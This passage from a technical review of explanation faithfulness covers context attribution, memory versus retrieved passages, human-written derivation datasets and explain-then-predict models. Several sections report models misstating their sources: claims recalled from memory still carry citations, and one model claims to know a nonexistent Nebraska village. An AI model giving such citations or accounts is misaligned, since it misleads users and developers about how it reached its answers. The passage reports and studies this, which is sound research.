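| present | present | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| removed | present | 0.80 | 1.39 |
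| present | removed | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| removed | removed | 0.01 | −4.60 |

Removing s2 lowers the log-odds by 1.55 when s4 is present and by 1.66 when it is not, so its weight is the average, about 1.6. By the same calculation, s4 has a weight of about 5.9 and s1 has a weight of 0. The penalty would shrink these numbers a little. The scores show that this model would probably have named the company without the sentence that connects the song to the album, even though an answer that cites s2 and s4 looks like a two-step argument and both sentences support the answer.

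On three datasets, including HotpotQA, removing the sentences ContextCite scored highest generally lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as removing sentences chosen by attention weights or similarity to the answer.

### Where removal fails

If s1 is replaced with a copy of s4 and s2 is left in place, the probability stays at 0.95 as long as either copy remains and falls to 0.05 only when both are removed. A method that removes one sentence at a time therefore gives both copies a score of zero, even though the company's name came from them. ContextCite also tries removing both, and gives each copy a weight of about 2.9, half the original score. But its formula then predicts a probability of 0.19 with both copies removed, nearly four times the true value. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear approximation to be inaccurate in such cases, and suggest checking its predictions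 on removals that were not used to fit it.

Long documents often state the same fact in more than one place, as when a summary repeats a figure from a chart. In *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), about a fifth of the questions from one benchmark needed a fact that also appeared somewhere the annotators had not marked. The researchers tested four models on questions with such copies. Between 41 and 56 percent of the correct answers stayed correct when the marked place was hidden, but became wrong when every known copy was hidden. These percentages are based on only 25 to 32 questions per model. Hiding every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read.

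A model's memory can act as another copy of a source sentence. If the model can recall who released Little Queen without s4, removing s4 changes little and s4 gets a low score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept this because their scores are meant to show what the answer relied on. However, a low score shows only that the model would have given much the same answer without s4. The model may still have taken the name from s4 when the sentence was present.

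Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on material that also appeared in the context, and compared how attribution methods ranked the passages before and after this training. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 (1 means identical) for four removal-based methods, including ContextCite. A low attribution score may therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knows what it contains.

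Some evidence suggests that models use passages in their context even when they could answer from memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained to identify whether an answer came from memory or from the context. When either source would have been enough, the classifier attributed 87.1 percent of answers to the context.

ContextCite can also miss indirect use of a source, because it keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed when it scores a later statement. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the first sentence of the answer, so ContextCite may not attribute the age to the source that gave the birth year. The same could happen with s2 if an answer names Little Queen before it names the company.

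### Changing the fact instead

Replacing a fact in the passages with a false one avoids part of this problem, because the passages and the model's memory then lead to different answers. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a date or other number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the new value, and from memory if it repeated the old one.

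By this test, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. The rate was 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 13.3 percent for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages. One model wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, although the edited text gave the year as 1866.

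With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 4.6 percent when the researchers moved dates by two to five years to 16.3 percent when they moved them by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the smaller changes give the fairer estimate. An early version of the test left the true value in some passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether other methods could identify the remembered claims without editing the passages and asking again. Classifiers that judge whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance, and neither did ContextCite on the one model they tried. They explain the classifiers' result by saying that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This is plausible for ordinary documents, but in their test the cited passages contradicted the remembered claims, so the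 classifiers had also failed to detect a wrong number.

The best method compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages. It mainly detected which values the model could recall from memory, which is a poor indicator of whether its answer came from memory or the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but it followed the edited text in 191 of those cases.

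These models are small, and the evidence on larger ones is less direct. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, given poor search results for scientific questions, answered mostly from what they had learned in training. This is an inference from how poorly the retrieved text supported their answers.

### Do models say which source they followed?

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model's answer could include a statement of which one it followed and why. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested such statements on 200 factual questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones, each paired with a document that gave a wrong answer. It tested eight models, including two both with and without a separate reasoning stage.

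Each question appeared in three of four kinds of prompt. Two kinds, one for famous subjects and one for obscure ones, presented the document after the model's own answer. The third told the model to use only the document, and the fourth told it to rely on its own knowledge. The model wrote out its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered. Jeripity Venkata excluded answers that matched neither the truth nor the document, which left 3,805 responses.

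In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and resisted it under another. The reasoning under the two prompts was still very similar, with an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answer stayed the same and 0.140 for unrelated questions. When asked for Tsutomu Seki's occupation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled in both responses that he was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet and taught guitar. In one response it then accepted the document's claim that he was a politician, and in the other it rejected the claim. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed reliably with its answer, and that result is based on 12 pairs.

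This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it first appears. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which a model would use to say which source it had followed. The remaining texts mostly recite facts about the same person, so one would expect them to be similar. The prompts also told the model to trust different sources, which is a good reason for an answer to change.

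On obscure questions, models were more likely to follow the document when they reported low confidence, and they reported more confidence when they already knew the fact. The second link was very weak, explaining about 2 percent of the variation. The study is correlational, so it cannot show that the stated confidence reflects what caused the choice.

In some responses, the model misreported the source of its answer. Llama 4 Maverick, given a document that placed The Hague in Douglas County, wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, though no such village exists. An automatic search flagged claims of independent knowledge in 3.6 to 15.2 percent of the responses that followed the document, depending on the model, but about 40 percent of the flags were false alarms.

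More often, a model may not mention the conflict at all. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models, including GPT-5.4, documents that argued for wrong answers to questions the models could answer correctly. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict, and those that did were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and two models with downloadable weights mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user, while Claude mentioned it more often in the justification.

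## Derivations written by people

Readers given a list of supporting sentences or an answer with citations still have to work out how the evidence leads to the answer. A derivation explains each step. Researchers who wanted systems to write derivations needed examples for training and references for scoring, and most paid people to produce both.

### RC-QED

Inoue and colleagues drew the questions for their 2019 collection, RC-QED, from WikiHop. Each WikiHop question contains an entity and a relation from a database, such as the river Pirsaat and "mouth of the watercourse", and the system picks the missing entity from a list. The researchers turned each question and its answer into a statement, such as "Pirsaat's mouth of the watercourse is Caspian sea", and gave it to three crowdworkers along with the passages.

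Each worker judged how well the passages supported the statement. Workers who accepted the statement chose the sentences they had based their judgement on and shortened each one to a single step. For the Pirsaat, one worker shortened a sentence listing the districts the river flows through to "The Pirsaat is a river in Azerbaijan". The worker then shortened a sentence about Azerbaijan's neighbours to "Azerbaijan is bounded by the Caspian Sea to the east".

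These two steps don't prove the statement, since a river in Azerbaijan could end somewhere else, and the worker marked it only as "likely". Another derivation in the same appendix is much worse. It is meant to show that the Grigorovich DI-3, a Soviet prototype from the 1930s, is a military aircraft:

1. The DI-3 is comparable to the Polikarpov I-5.
2. The I-5 was retired and the Ilyushin Il-2 became available.
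3. The Il-2's successor, the Il-10, is a military aircraft.

Each step mentions an aircraft that also appears in the next step, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The first passage describes the DI-3 as a two-seat fighter, which would have been enough to support the conclusion.

The finished collection has 11,972 questions. According to the workers' pooled judgements, the passages could not answer 5,431 of them, or about 45 percent.

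### Similar words, wrong answers

The main model that Inoue and colleagues tested on RC-QED, like their shortest-path program, treats the passages as a graph of entities joined by phrases. For each possible answer, it collects the paths from the question's entity to that answer. A neural network turns the paths into vectors, gives each path a weight, and estimates the probability that the relation in the question holds between the two entities. The model picks the most probable answer and outputs the path with the largest weight as its derivation. If no answer is probable enough, it labels the question unanswerable.

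This model can learn from correct answers alone. In a second version, Inoue and colleagues also trained the weights to favour paths that matched the workers' derivations.

They scored the printed derivations with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the output and the reference, even if other words come between them. Precision is the length of that series divided by the length of the output, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. They also used BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words.

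| | Answer precision | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path program | 3.6 | 41.5 | 31.3 |
| Path-ranking model | 45.2 | 44.7 | 30.9 |
| Path-ranking model trained on human derivations | 45.4 | 46.1 | 33.4 |

Training on human derivations brought the model's own derivations slightly closer to the references and hardly changed its answers. In a separate test on WikiHop, where the model had to answer every question, accuracy rose from 51.4 to 52.7 percent. Inoue and colleagues suggest that the extra training discourages the model from relying on paths that only work for the training questions. Training on derivations can have this effect because the path weights also affect the answer. A model that writes its explanation separately could learn to imitate human derivations without changing its answers.

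In the first two rows of the table, the derivation scores barely reflect how often each system answered correctly. The shortest-path program's answers were almost always wrong, but its derivations scored only about three points lower on ROUGE-L than those of a model that was right nearly half the time, and slightly higher on BLEU-4.

Suppose, for example, that a system gives the wrong company for Barracuda and explains: "Barracuda is on the album Little Queen. Little Queen was released by Capitol Records." Thirteen of the fourteen words match the correct derivation, so the ROUGE-L F1 is 0.93, even though the one wrong word, "Capitol", makes the answer wrong.

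The scores were also a poor guide to faithfulness. The shortest-path program's derivations accurately describe how it chose its answers, but they had the lowest ROUGE-L score of the three.

### R4C

For the 2020 version, R4C, Inoue and colleagues switched to HotpotQA and gave derivations a fixed form. Each step consists of an entity, a relation and another entity:

- Barracuda | is on the album | Little Queen
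- Little Queen | was released by | Portrait Records

Workers could phrase the relations in their own words and include facts that the passages only imply. In the HotpotQA question about the musician from Mother Love Bone, one such fact is that Andrew Wood was a member of the band.

Forty-five of the 256 crowdworkers who took a qualification test passed. Three of them worked on each question, for 30 cents apiece. They first had to answer the question themselves, choosing from four options or "neither", which encouraged them to read the passages. They then clicked on a sentence and filled in the three parts of a step with the help of suggested phrases. Inoue and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who chose a wrong answer or "neither", and kept only questions that still had three derivations.

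They then showed other workers a question and a derivation and asked whether the derivation alone was enough to answer the question. A majority said yes for 95.2 percent of 7,623 derivations. Agreement between individual workers was only fair, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.263, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But when nearly everyone says yes, chance alone produces a lot of agreement, which keeps alpha low. Two experts also compared 50 derivation steps with their source sentences to check whether the steps were true to the text, and both accepted 48 of them.

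The final collection has 4,588 questions and 13,764 derivations, about two thirds of which have two steps.

To score a system's derivation, a program pairs its steps with those of a human derivation. The similarity of two steps is the average of three comparisons:

a = ( s(first entities) + s(relations) + s(second entities) ) / 3

Here s compares two phrases by their spelling. It is based on the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one phrase into the other, and runs from 0 to 1. The program tries every way of pairing the steps one to one and keeps the pairing with the highest total, c. It does this for all three human derivations and uses the one with the highest c:

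precision = c / number of steps in the system's derivation

recall = c / number of steps in the human derivation

In the paper's worked case, a system gives three steps and the human derivation has five. The best pairing has similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, which sum to c = 1.9. Precision is 1.9/3 = 0.633 and recall is 1.9/5 = 0.380, which gives an F1 of 0.475.

Comparing spelling can score a contradiction higher than a paraphrase. Suppose the reference relation is "was released by", and s is 1 minus the distance divided by the length of the longer phrase. The paraphrase "was put out by" then has a similarity of 0.47, while "was not released by", which contradicts the reference, has a similarity of 0.79.

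Having several references helps with paraphrases. Inoue and colleagues had qualified workers write new derivations for 100 questions and scored them against one, two or three references:

| References | F1 for entities | F1 for relations | F1 for whole steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.4 | 55.5 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 73.2 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 70.0 | 75.6 |

The relations gained most because people word them in more ways, such as "is in", "is a town in" and "is located in". With three references, a competent person scores about 76, so that score is a realistic ceiling for a system.

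Inoue and colleagues compared this ceiling with two simple programs that work from the supporting sentences. The first extracts every relation it can find, and its F1 was only 16.5 because most of those relations were irrelevant. The second writes one step per sentence from the article's title, the main verb and the first phrase after the verb, and its F1 was 55.4.

They concluded from the gap between 55.4 and 75.6 that writing derivations takes more than finding the supporting sentences. That is fair, but the second program uses neither the question nor the answer and still reaches nearly three quarters of the human score. A system would have to score well above 55 for the result to be much evidence of its ability to reason.

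### Derivations from a database, and for arithmetic

A few thousand questions are too few to train a large system from scratch. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* solved this by doing without annotators. Its collection, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has 192,606 questions, which a program made from hand-written templates and from facts in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. One question asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. Its derivation is two database entries: the 7th Earl's father was the 6th Earl, and the 6th Earl's father was the 5th Earl. The program also has 28 rules such as this one:

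father(a, b) and father(b, c) → grandfather(a, c)

Like R4C's first version, the paper classes its derivations as introspective explanations, though in this case nobody's reasoning went into them.

The method can produce steps that the passages don't support. For example, the database records that Rakel Dink was married to Hrant Dink, but the sentence chosen as evidence only says that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation. A manual check found such mismatches in 8 of 100 sampled questions.

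Graduate students who reconstructed the database entries averaged an F1 of 75.6, compared with 92.6 for picking the supporting sentences. The paper suggests that the students often identified the right person or place but used a different name from the one in the reference. A model tested on the same 100 questions scored 16.7 on the entries and 69.9 on the sentences.

Questions that involve counting or arithmetic need another kind of step. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *R3*, annotated more than 60,000 questions of this sort, many of them about American football. One asks how many field goals of over 40 yards a match report mentions. The annotation has three parts:

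1. Turn the question into operations: count(filter(over 40 yards, field goals)).
2. Find the field goals in the passage: 48, 29 and 41 yards.
3. Carry out the operations: 48 and 41 pass the filter, so the answer is 2.

Workers chose the operations from a fixed list and marked the numbers in the text. Software then drafted the third part for the workers to correct. In random checks, validators accepted 95.92 percent of the annotations. Because each operation has a fixed meaning, a program can check the last part of such a derivation, which isn't possible with free text.

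### School science questions

School science questions seldom show which facts are needed to answer them, and people disagree about how much an explanation should include. In *WorldTree*, Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with a question about which feature would best help a tree survive a forest fire, where the answer is thick bark. A teacher might only need to hear that bark is a protective covering. A pupil might also need to know that thicker things resist damage better, and a five-year-old might need to be told that protecting something means preventing harm.

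The annotators aimed for slightly more detail than a young child would need. They explained 1,680 questions, using an average of 6.3 sentences for each. Each annotator needed about 60 hours of training, and every explanation went through four rounds of review.

Each sentence had to share words with the question, the answer or another sentence, so that the explanation formed a connected graph. The annotators therefore had to include sentences such as "To add means to increase", which only connect the wording of two others. Jansen and colleagues call these "lexical glue" and describe the category as artificial. A system that reasoned well might omit these sentences and receive a lower score.

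Khot, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *QASC*, had crowdworkers start with the derivation and write the question afterwards. Each worker received one science fact, searched a large collection of sentences for another that would combine with it, wrote down what followed from the two, and turned this conclusion into a multiple-choice question. One pair of facts is:

- Antigens are found on cancer cells and the cells of transplanted organs.
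- Anything that can trigger an immune response is called an antigen.

The worker concluded from these that transplanted organs can trigger an immune response, and asked, "What can trigger immune response?" Antigens are the link, like Little Queen in the Barracuda question, and workers had to leave the link out of the question. Five other workers then tried each question, and Khot and colleagues dropped any that two or more got wrong or thought had no answer. The collection has 9,980 questions.

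The two facts don't quite amount to a proof, because the reader also has to accept that if an organ carries something that triggers a response, the organ triggers it too. People make this step without noticing, but the derivation omits it.

A single pair of facts per question also gives a system no examples of bad derivations. Jhamtani and Clark (2020), in *Learning to Explain*, provided some in a collection called eQASC. For each QASC question, a search program proposed up to ten pairs of facts that shared words with the question, the answer and each other. Three crowdworkers judged whether each pair was a reasonable argument for the answer. Two pairs for the claim that sponges eat krill and plankton show why word overlap isn't enough:

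| Facts | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Filter feeders eat krill and plankton. Sponges are filter feeders. | Valid |
| Whales eat krill and plankton, which are tiny animals. Sponges contain microscopic animals. | Invalid |

The workers accepted about 26 percent of the 98,780 pairs. Two workers judging the same pair agreed on its validity 74 percent of the time, so the labels are usable but noisy.

Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, asked annotators to write out every inference. In their collection, EntailmentBank, each derivation is a tree. It starts from known facts, combines them into intermediate conclusions, and ends with the answer written as a statement. One question is about a bar of chocolate left in the sun: which of its properties changed as it melted? The answer is its shape, and the tree runs roughly as follows:

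1. Chocolate is usually a solid, and solids have a definite shape. Therefore, solid chocolate has a definite shape.
2. Chocolate is usually a solid, and melting means changing from a solid to a liquid. Therefore, chocolate changes from a solid to a liquid when it melts.
3. Chocolate becomes a liquid when it melts, and liquids have a variable shape. Therefore, melted chocolate has a variable shape.
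4. Solid chocolate has a definite shape and melted chocolate has a variable one. Therefore, the shape of chocolate changes when it melts.

A reader can check each line separately. Three trained annotators built 1,840 trees in about 600 paid hours, or about 20 minutes per tree. The average tree has 7.6 sentences and 3.2 inferences.

The collections described so far differ in size, form and the people who made them:

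| Collection | Size | Form of the derivation | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-QED | 11,972 questions | Shortened sentences | Crowdworkers |
| R4C | 4,588 questions, three derivations each | Entity, relation, entity | Crowdworkers who passed a test |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 192,606 questions | Database entries | A program using templates and rules |
| R3 | Over 60,000 questions | Operations on items from the text | Trained workers, partly with software |
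| WorldTree | 1,680 questions | Linked sentences, 6.3 on average | Trained annotators |
| QASC | 9,980 questions | Two facts and a conclusion | Crowdworkers |
| eQASC | 98,780 pairs of facts for QASC questions | Two facts, marked valid or invalid | A search program, with crowdworkers as judges |
| EntailmentBank | 1,840 questions | Trees of inferences | Trained annotators |

### One answer, many derivations

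Most of these collections have one reference derivation per question, although an answer may have many valid ones. Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, measured how much this matters. They used an enlarged version of WorldTree, in which one question asks what is likely to happen when people clear trees from the land, and the answer is soil erosion. The reference derivation is that roots are part of a plant, that plant roots inhibit erosion, and that removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. A model's explanation was that tree roots decrease erosion and that erosion increases with deforestation. This explanation is good but shares no facts with the reference, so the automatic score counted all of it as wrong.

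Science teachers rated 126,000 facts for relevance to particular questions. For each question, they found about 18 relevant facts missing from the reference explanation, which contained 6 on average. Even with these ratings, automatic scoring underestimated the share of complete explanations by up to 36 percent compared with expert judgement. The researchers doubt that anyone could collect enough alternative explanations, as R4C did, when explanations are longer than two or three facts.

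Dalvi and colleagues had the same problem with entailment trees. Automatic scoring counted 35.6 percent of their model's trees as fully correct, while people who checked 50 of them accepted 58 percent. For the chocolate question, the model used the same facts as the annotator but combined them in a different order, so its tree scored zero for its inferences even though it was valid.

For QASC, Storks and colleagues measured how often a search system recovered the exact pair of facts that the crowdworker had used. When they repeated the search behind eQASC, they found the pair among the top ten for 31.1 percent of the validation questions. Jhamtani and Clark's crowdworkers judged that the same kind of search had found at least one valid pair for 76 percent. A system scored against the original pair could therefore give a valid explanation for many questions and get no credit.

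Storks and colleagues improved the search by considering more candidates, adding a method that compares meanings, and having a language model rank the results. The share of validation questions with the original pair in the top ten rose to 38.1 percent. On the test questions, the share rose only from 34.1 to 36.4 percent, although the pair was in the top 200 for 51.1 percent of them. These figures measure how well the system recovers the facts one person chose, so they probably understate how often it finds a valid explanation.

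### Newer collections

In recent collections, the derivation is usually a series of simpler questions with their answers. *Omanic* (2026) has 967 four-step questions, each with a sub-question and answer for every step, so researchers can see where a model goes wrong. Its annotators and expert reviewers spent over 300 hours on them. Models made more errors at later steps, as mistakes carried over from earlier ones. Writing out the reasoning helped less when the model didn't know the facts it needed.

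Other researchers use programs to draft the chains and people to check them. For *Demystifying deep search* (2025), two researchers reviewed about 450 chains that had already passed automatic checks. They traced each chain step by step and tried to answer the question with and without the evidence. They kept 200 and rejected the rest, more than half, often because the evidence didn't address the question, a logical link was missing, or the question gave away part of the path.

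*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) also supplies sub-questions and their answers, but many of its sub-questions have several plausible answers. A model may have to try one, find that it fails, and go back to try another. The reference gives only the path that works, so a model that reported its false starts would match it less closely than one that left them out.

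Researchers don't always use the derivations that a collection provides. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) tested models on StrategyQA, an older set of yes-or-no questions, and gave them the relevant facts but not the annotated steps for combining them.

### Why a match cannot show faithfulness

A score based on human-written references has the following form, which shows why Jacovi and Goldberg reject it as a test of faithfulness:

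score = f(model's explanation, human explanation)

The formula doesn't include the computation that produced the answer, so a model that retrieved the record company from memory can score as well as one that derived it from Little Queen. A better similarity measure or a hundred more references wouldn't change this.

Wrong answers make the problem worse. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation method should work as well for a model's mistakes as for its successes. Suppose a model answers "Capitol Records" because that is the first company named in the passages. A faithful explanation would give that reason, but it would score badly because the annotators explained only correct answers. The model would score better if it imitated a human derivation instead, which would mislead a developer trying to find out what went wrong.

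Replacing the references with human judges solves the problem of alternative derivations, since a judge can accept a valid argument that no annotator wrote. The test still doesn't measure faithfulness, because the judges see only the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg add that, for similar reasons, people cannot supply examples of faithful explanations to train a model on. An annotator can supply a good argument for the answer, but it often doesn't even record how a person found that answer. RC-QED's workers saw the answer before they wrote their steps, and QASC's workers wrote the derivation before there was a question.

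Later work has largely accepted the distinction. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats comparisons with human explanations as a matter of plausibility and discusses faithfulness separately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does the same, but notes that researchers can only measure faithfulness indirectly and that different methods can lead to different conclusions.

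Plausibility could still be a rough guide to faithfulness if the two tended to go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them in explanations from several models, but urges caution because the sample was small. GPT-4o graded the explanations for plausibility, with human explanations as references, and a separate test measured faithfulness by altering the models' hidden states. Larger models also tended to write better explanations, so general ability may have raised both scores. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the more human-like of two explanations from the same model is more faithful.

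Human derivations can also be used to test whether a system can produce a valid derivation. Dalvi and colleagues treat EntailmentBank this way, asking whether each conclusion follows from the facts given for it and leaving aside which parts would be useful to show a reader. A valid derivation is useful however the model arrived at its answer. Someone who wants to know who released Barracuda can check both steps against the passages and accept the answer, even if the model retrieved the company's name from memory and worked backwards.

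This defence holds only if the test measures validity, and similarity to a reference derivation is a poor measure of that. Scoring by similarity penalises valid derivations that differ from the reference, as with the soil erosion question, and can reward invalid ones, as with the changed record company. Judging each step, as eQASC's workers and EntailmentBank's reviewers did, comes closer to measuring validity but costs more.

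A low score is also hard to interpret. A model that cannot write a valid derivation may still combine the right facts internally, just as a person may solve a problem without being able to explain how. A high score shows that the model can write a good argument for the answers tested, but not whether it relies on such arguments or on a shortcut. A developer also needs to know this to predict the model's answers to new questions.

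## Models that write an explanation with the answer

A language model can write a derivation before its answer or after it. The order matters because each word can depend only on the input and the words already written. Let x be the question with any passages, e the explanation and a the answer. The probability that a model produces a particular explanation and answer can be split in two ways:

Explanation first: p(e, a | x) = p(e | x) × p(a | x, e)

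Answer first: p(e, a | x) = p(a | x) × p(e | x, a)

Here p(a | x, e) is the probability of the answer given the question and the explanation. Mathematically, the joint probability of the answer and explanation can be factored in either order. In practice, the order determines whether the model already has the explanation when it writes the answer, or the answer when it writes the explanation.

Suppose a model answers "Portrait Records" and then explains that Barracuda is on Little Queen, which Portrait Records released. The explanation may be accurate, but the written steps cannot have caused the answer, because the model wrote them afterward. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation.

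Steps written before the answer can affect it, but they don't have to. If p(a | x, e) is the same whatever e contains, the explanation has no effect on the answer. A model that links Barracuda directly to Portrait Records could give the same answer whether its two steps were about Little Queen or another album. It might also select the answer first and then write steps that lead to it.

A single network can write the answer and the explanation in one sequence, but one still comes before the other, so the same limits apply. Lyu (2024), in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models*, groups these joint systems with systems whose answering part receives both the question and the explanation. Lyu reserves the term "explain-then-predict" for systems whose answering part receives only the explanation, so that p(a | x, e) becomes p(a | e).

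### Both orders on e-SNLI

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built models of both kinds in *e-SNLI*. The models receive two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The correct label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. Crowdworkers saw the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote an explanation. In one pair, the premise describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the hypothesis is about a young mother playing with her daughter. The label is neutral, and the worker wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

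Models could often guess the label without reading the premise, which was one reason to want them to write explanations. On 100 test pairs, a network that saw only the hypothesis got 66 labels right, while another that also saw only the hypothesis got only about 7 explanations right. Explanations are therefore harder to produce by this shortcut. However, a model that writes a good explanation may still have used the shortcut to choose its label.

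In the answer-first model, a shared network turned the two sentences into vectors. A classifier chose the label from them, and another part of the model used the same vectors and the chosen label to write the explanation. Training minimised a weighted sum of the two errors:

total error = 0.6 × label error + 0.4 × explanation error

In the explanation-first version, one network wrote the explanation from the two sentences, and a separately trained network then chose the label from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues also tried adding attention, which let the first network give more weight to particular words of the input.

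| | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The explanation scores come from checking the first 100 test examples by hand. For the answer-first model, they cover only the 80 examples with a correct label. Camburu and colleagues conclude that explaining first slightly lowers accuracy but gives more reason to trust that a correct label has the right reasons behind it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, though, because they chose the answer-first model's settings for label accuracy and the other two models' settings for how well those models predicted human explanations. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argues more cautiously that explaining first makes a faithful explanation more likely.

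The network that read only explanations chose the correct label 96.83 percent of the time when people had written them. Some of this success may come from the wording. As Lyu points out, explanations of the form "X implies Y" usually go with entailment, so a network can often pick the label without following the argument. In other cases, the explanation doesn't determine the label. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", but also why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park". Kumar and Talukdar's *NILE* (2020) writes an explanation for each of the three labels and compares them before choosing a label.

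### The same explanation before and after

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, tried generating explanations both before and after the answer on multiple-choice questions. Crowdworkers who had been told the right answer wrote the explanations in the paper's dataset, CoS-E. For a question about what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, the answer is "have fun" and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

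The researchers then trained two versions of GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, to write such explanations. The explanation-first version received the question and the choices, followed by "commonsense says". The answer-first version also received the chosen answer, followed by "because". The two often wrote nearly the same thing. Asked where hikers had put their food, the explanation-first version wrote "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies", and the answer-first version wrote "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies". Crowdworkers who saw only an explanation guessed the answer correctly 42 percent of the time with either version. A reader therefore can't reliably tell from the text whether an explanation was written before the answer.

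In the explanation-first system, a BERT classifier received the question, the explanation and the choices. It answered 72.6 percent of the development questions correctly, compared with 63.8 percent for BERT without explanations. But on a harder version of the test, with five choices instead of three, it scored 55.7 percent, slightly below the 56.7 percent for BERT without explanations.

In some of the errors, the answer doesn't follow from the explanation written before it. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, the explanation was "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", and "dresser drawers" was one of the choices, but BERT picked another. Other answers did depend on the explanations. When Rajani and colleagues replaced 50 explanations with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60 to 30 percent.

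### Answer and explanation in one sequence

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained a single model to answer and explain, rather than using a separate part for each. They started with T5, a Google model that takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. They put the word "explain" before the input and trained the model to write the answer, then "explanation:", then the explanation. For a film review that criticized the acting, the target was "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". They could mix training examples with and without explanations, because the model learned to explain only when the input began with "explain".

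"WT5?! Training Text-to-Text Models to Explain their Predictions" tested its largest model, with 11 billion parameters, on e-SNLI, CoS-E, a collection of film reviews, and MultiRC, a collection of reading comprehension questions. In the last two, the explanations are passages copied from the input. Five crowdworkers judged whether each explanation supported the answer.

| | Answer score | Model's explanations accepted | Human explanations accepted |
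|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 92.3 | 90% | 78% |
| CoS-E | 82.7 | 30% | 16% |
| Film reviews | 99.0 | 94% | 99% |
| MultiRC | 86.6 | 50% | 51% |

The answer score is accuracy, except for MultiRC, which uses F1. The human explanations in CoS-E were a low standard to beat. For example, one worker wrote "health complications" to explain why you fill a printer with ink.

These judgements measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The model also needed few examples to learn the expected style. Trained with only 100 human explanations from e-SNLI, it had a higher BLEU score than Camburu and colleagues' models, which were trained on the whole dataset. Narang and colleagues warn that the model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" that doesn't describe how it reached the answer.

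### Do the answer and explanation depend on the same input?

If an explanation is faithful, whatever affects the answer should usually affect the explanation too. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested this in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, using e-SNLI, both versions of CoS-E, and smaller T5 models that wrote the answer and the explanation together.

They first compared these joint models with pairs of separate models, in which one model wrote an explanation and the other then chose an answer. They trained a reader on human explanations to choose the answer without seeing the question, then gave it explanations from each source. On the three-choice version of CoS-E, the reader was right 62.0 percent of the time with the joint model's explanations and 53.5 percent with the separate explainer's. The separate explainer had never learned to answer questions,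 yet it had to work out an answer implicitly before explaining it.

Even human explanations did not always contain enough information on their own. On the five-choice version, accuracy with them rose from 68.6 to 80.8 percent when the reader could also see the question. The sentence about hamburgers, for instance, was written to be read with the question.

For the test they call robustness equivalence, Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of the input words. If the answer and explanation are closely connected inside the model, they should break down at about the same level of noise. The researchers measured an explanation's quality by how much it helped another model find the correct answer:

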